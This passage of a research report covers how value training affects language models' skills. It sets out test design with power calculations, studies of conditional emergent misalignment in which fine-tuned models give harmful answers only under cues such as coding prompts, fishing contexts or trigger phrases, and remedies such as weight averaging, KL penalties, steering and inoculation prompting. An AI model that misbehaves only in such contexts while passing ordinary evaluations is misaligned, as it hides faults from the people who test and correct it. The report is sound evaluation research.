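If a language model grades the code's security, the developer should first delete the customer's name from the code so that the name can't affect the grade.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Value-trained models and controls lose the same amount | Fine-tuning itself |
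| Value-trained models do worse than controls, even on the retries | Capability loss |
| Value-trained models do worse than controls, but the retries close the gap | Change of disposition |
| Value-trained models do worse than controls only in political or emotional contexts | Context-dependent loss |
| All the models do worse with any unusual customer | Sensitivity to odd details |

A context-dependent loss should be measured by how much more the context worsens the value-trained models' results than the controls'. If mentioning a political group raises the share of vulnerable programs from 19% to 24% for the value-trained models and from 19% to 20% for the controls, value training accounts for 4 of the 5 percentage points.

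### How many responses the test needs

Suppose the developer wants to detect a rise in vulnerable code from 19%, the baseline in CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1, to 24%. Power is the chance that a test detects a real effect of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of responses needed in each condition is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

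where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. This gives

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.1539 + 0.1824)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}055$$

CrowdStrike collected 250 responses for each version of its prompt, which would detect such a rise only about 28% of the time.

The formula applies to one comparison between independent responses, so a real test usually needs more responses. If each task gets five responses with a correlation of 0.3, the number needed per condition rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, to about 2,320. Using the same tasks in both conditions offsets some of this increase. Testing ten political groups with a strict correction for multiple comparisons takes about 1,790 independent responses per condition. Showing that the rise is 5 points larger in the value-trained models than in the controls takes about 2,020 responses in each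 of four conditions, because all four rates are uncertain.

Extra responses can't compensate for too few training runs. Suppose the rate of vulnerable code varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With one value-trained model and one control, 1,055 responses from each would give about 32% power instead of 80%. Spreading the same number of responses over five models of each kind would give about 63%. Comparing two prompts within one model largely avoids this problem, because both sets of responses come from the same weights.

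### Why a clean result can mislead

Even a large test can miss bad behaviour if its prompts don't resemble the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. In half of the test, a system prompt told the model to put its answer inside a short piece of Python code. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers, averaged over three training seeds:

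| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, ordinary prompt | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern after training on insecure code and after training on bad security advice. The model trained on the advice gave more misaligned answers when the user asked for an explanation suitable for a complete beginner.

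This is likely because a model can fit both kinds of training data by behaving badly in settings that resemble the harmful examples and well everywhere else. The cue can be an ordinary topic. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and its score on TruthfulQA didn't fall. But when a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

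This split may not require any good data. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* describes training three model families only on harmful examples with trigger phrases, and attributes the containment to the triggers themselves.

The new results also qualify Betley and colleagues' finding that training models on insecure code requested for teaching doesn't make them broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 and seven seeds, and again found almost no misaligned answers to ordinary prompts. When they presented the questions as material for a class, the rate of misaligned answers rose to 7.1%. With the same wording, GPT-4o's rate was 0.3%.

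Training on good data after the harmful data worked much better than mixing the two. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions asked with the coding prompt. That is about ten times its rate without the prompt, but far below the 22.3% in the table.

These experiments measured harmful answers, not technical skill, but an ordinary coding benchmark could miss a problem in the same way. Suppose a model writes vulnerable code 24% of the time when a prompt mentions a certain group and 19% of the time otherwise. If 1% of the benchmark's prompts mention the group, the overall rate rises by only 0.05 percentage points.

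A developer should therefore include technical tasks written in the style of each part of the training data. Riché and nielsrolf (2026) likewise warn in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that differences between training and test prompts can distort findings about how training generalises. If all the training examples share a system prompt, the developer should test both with and without it. These tests won't find every cue, particularly if the developer doesn't know which training examples are harmful.

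### Remedies tested on older skills

Mixing general data into value training keeps a model practicing other tasks. InstructGPT's training, for example, mixed in pretraining text. The added data requires more computing, and a small sample of text can't cover everything the model learned in pretraining.

Averaging a model's weights from before and after training needs no extra data. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tested this on models trained to follow human preferences. If θ₀ stands for the weights before that training and θ for the weights after it, the averaged model is

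$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

Averaging the weights from before and after training with α = 0.2 keeps a fifth of each change, so a weight that moved from 1.0 to 1.5 becomes 1.1. Lin and colleagues recommend this value. In a model with 3 billion weights, averaging balanced human preferences and older skills better than nearly all the alternatives they tried, including early stopping, LoRA and penalties on changes to the weights. On two of three kinds of test, it also beat adding pretraining text, even with four times as much of that text as new training data.

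They then allowed α to differ between the lower, middle and upper layers. On Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion weights, this raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. Its answers also beat GPT-4's 9.3% of the time, up from 8.1%. These gains are small, and none of the tests involved writing code. In the smaller model, averaging also generally lost some of the improvement that the training was meant to produce.

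LoRA involves a similar compromise. Lin and colleagues found that it reduced forgetting but also weakened the intended training. It doesn't reliably prevent a loss of skill, since EMERGE used LoRA and Ministral-3-14B still got worse. Smaller LoRA matrices seem to limit the spread of values. When Graham and colleagues made Gemma's matrices smaller by halving their rank, the average political shift fell from −0.039 to −0.020 for right-leaning economics and from +0.087 to +0.060 for left-leaning economics. However, they trained only one model with each setting.

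For refusal training, the best-supported remedy is still to have the model rewrite the safety data in its own words, which restored most of the lost reasoning accuracy.

### Remedies tested on the spread of values

Graham and colleagues also retrained GPT-4.1 on the economics data mixed with an equal amount of generic data, 200 answers on subjects such as programming and productivity. The left-leaning model kept about half of its average shift (+0.10 instead of +0.20), and the shift remained significant in all ten categories. The right-leaning model kept only a tenth (−0.02 instead of −0.20), and its shift was significant in two categories. They suggest that diluting the data works better when the training goes against GPT-4.1's existing left-leaning views.

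No arithmetic scores are reported for the models trained with generic data mixed in, and the models trained without it showed no clear loss in arithmetic to repair. Adding generic data to the false food-safety claims would be a more useful test, because training on those claims did damage GPT-4.1's arithmetic.

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared several remedies on small Qwen models. The table shows how often models gave misaligned answers to general questions after training on bad legal advice. It also shows how well models learned arithmetic in which symbols like + and × had swapped meanings, and how well another model did on GSM8K after reinforcement learning on that dataset.

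| Remedy | Misaligned answers | Swapped symbols | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 30.0% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 2.2% | 0.0% | 87.7% |
| Steering towards "evil" during training | 1.0% | 34.9% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 16.5% | 34.6% | 91.0% |
| 5% random general data | 2.3% | 28.5% | 91.3% |
| 5% selected general data | 0.8% | 36.1% | not reported |

The KL penalty discourages the model from changing the probabilities of its answers. It adds a term to the training loss:

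$$L = L_{\text{training}} + \lambda\, KL$$

A larger penalty weight, λ, keeps the model closer to the original. This limited misalignment but also stopped the model from learning the swapped symbols, which require very different answers. The penalty slightly improved results on questions in Faroese, so it doesn't always hinder learning. A different penalty, on changes in the model's internal activity, had almost no effect on misalignment.

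Steering during training adds a direction for a bad trait to the model's internal activity while it trains. If h is the activity at one layer and v the direction for "evil", training uses

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

The added direction already makes bad answers more likely, so the weights don't have to change as much to fit them. The developer removes the direction after training. The method cut misalignment by an average of 96.6% across four harmful datasets. But steering worked badly with reinforcement learning, where the model has to learn from its own answers. GSM8K accuracy fell from 66.3% to 38.3% during training, and even with a fifth of the steering strength it didn't improve. Kaczér and colleagues ran few broad benchmarks, so their results don't show how steering affects general knowledge tests such as MMLU.

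Inoculation prompting does something similar with words, by adding an instruction to misbehave to the training prompts. The model then learns to give bad answers when it sees the instruction, instead of changing its general behaviour. This association can persist after training. When Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 to give wrong trivia answers under such an instruction, repeating the instruction later produced misaligned answers to 18.4% of general questions. Adding written-out reasoning to the training data reduced this to 3.1%. For GPT-4.1, the rate was 21.6% after training on another model's answers and 11.6% after training on its own.

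The selected general data consisted of examples that misaligned models predicted much less accurately than an aligned model did. Adding this data reduced misalignment by 94.3% on average and produced more coherent answers than adding random data. The overhead is small, since 5% more data was enough and the examples only need to be scored once. But Dubiński and colleagues point out that this is still a form of data mixing, which can hide misalignment instead of removing it.

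The arithmetic columns show whether each remedy interferes with learning something new, but not whether it protects the model's existing skills during value training. The same limitation applies to Zhang and colleagues' freezing of political neurons.

A direct test would apply these remedies to value training known to cause a large loss, such as training a reasoning model on short refusals. The KL penalty is a good candidate because Shenfeld and colleagues found a link between KL divergence and forgetting. The difficulty would be choosing a penalty strong enough to preserve long reasoning on mathematics problems but weak enough to let the model learn to refuse.
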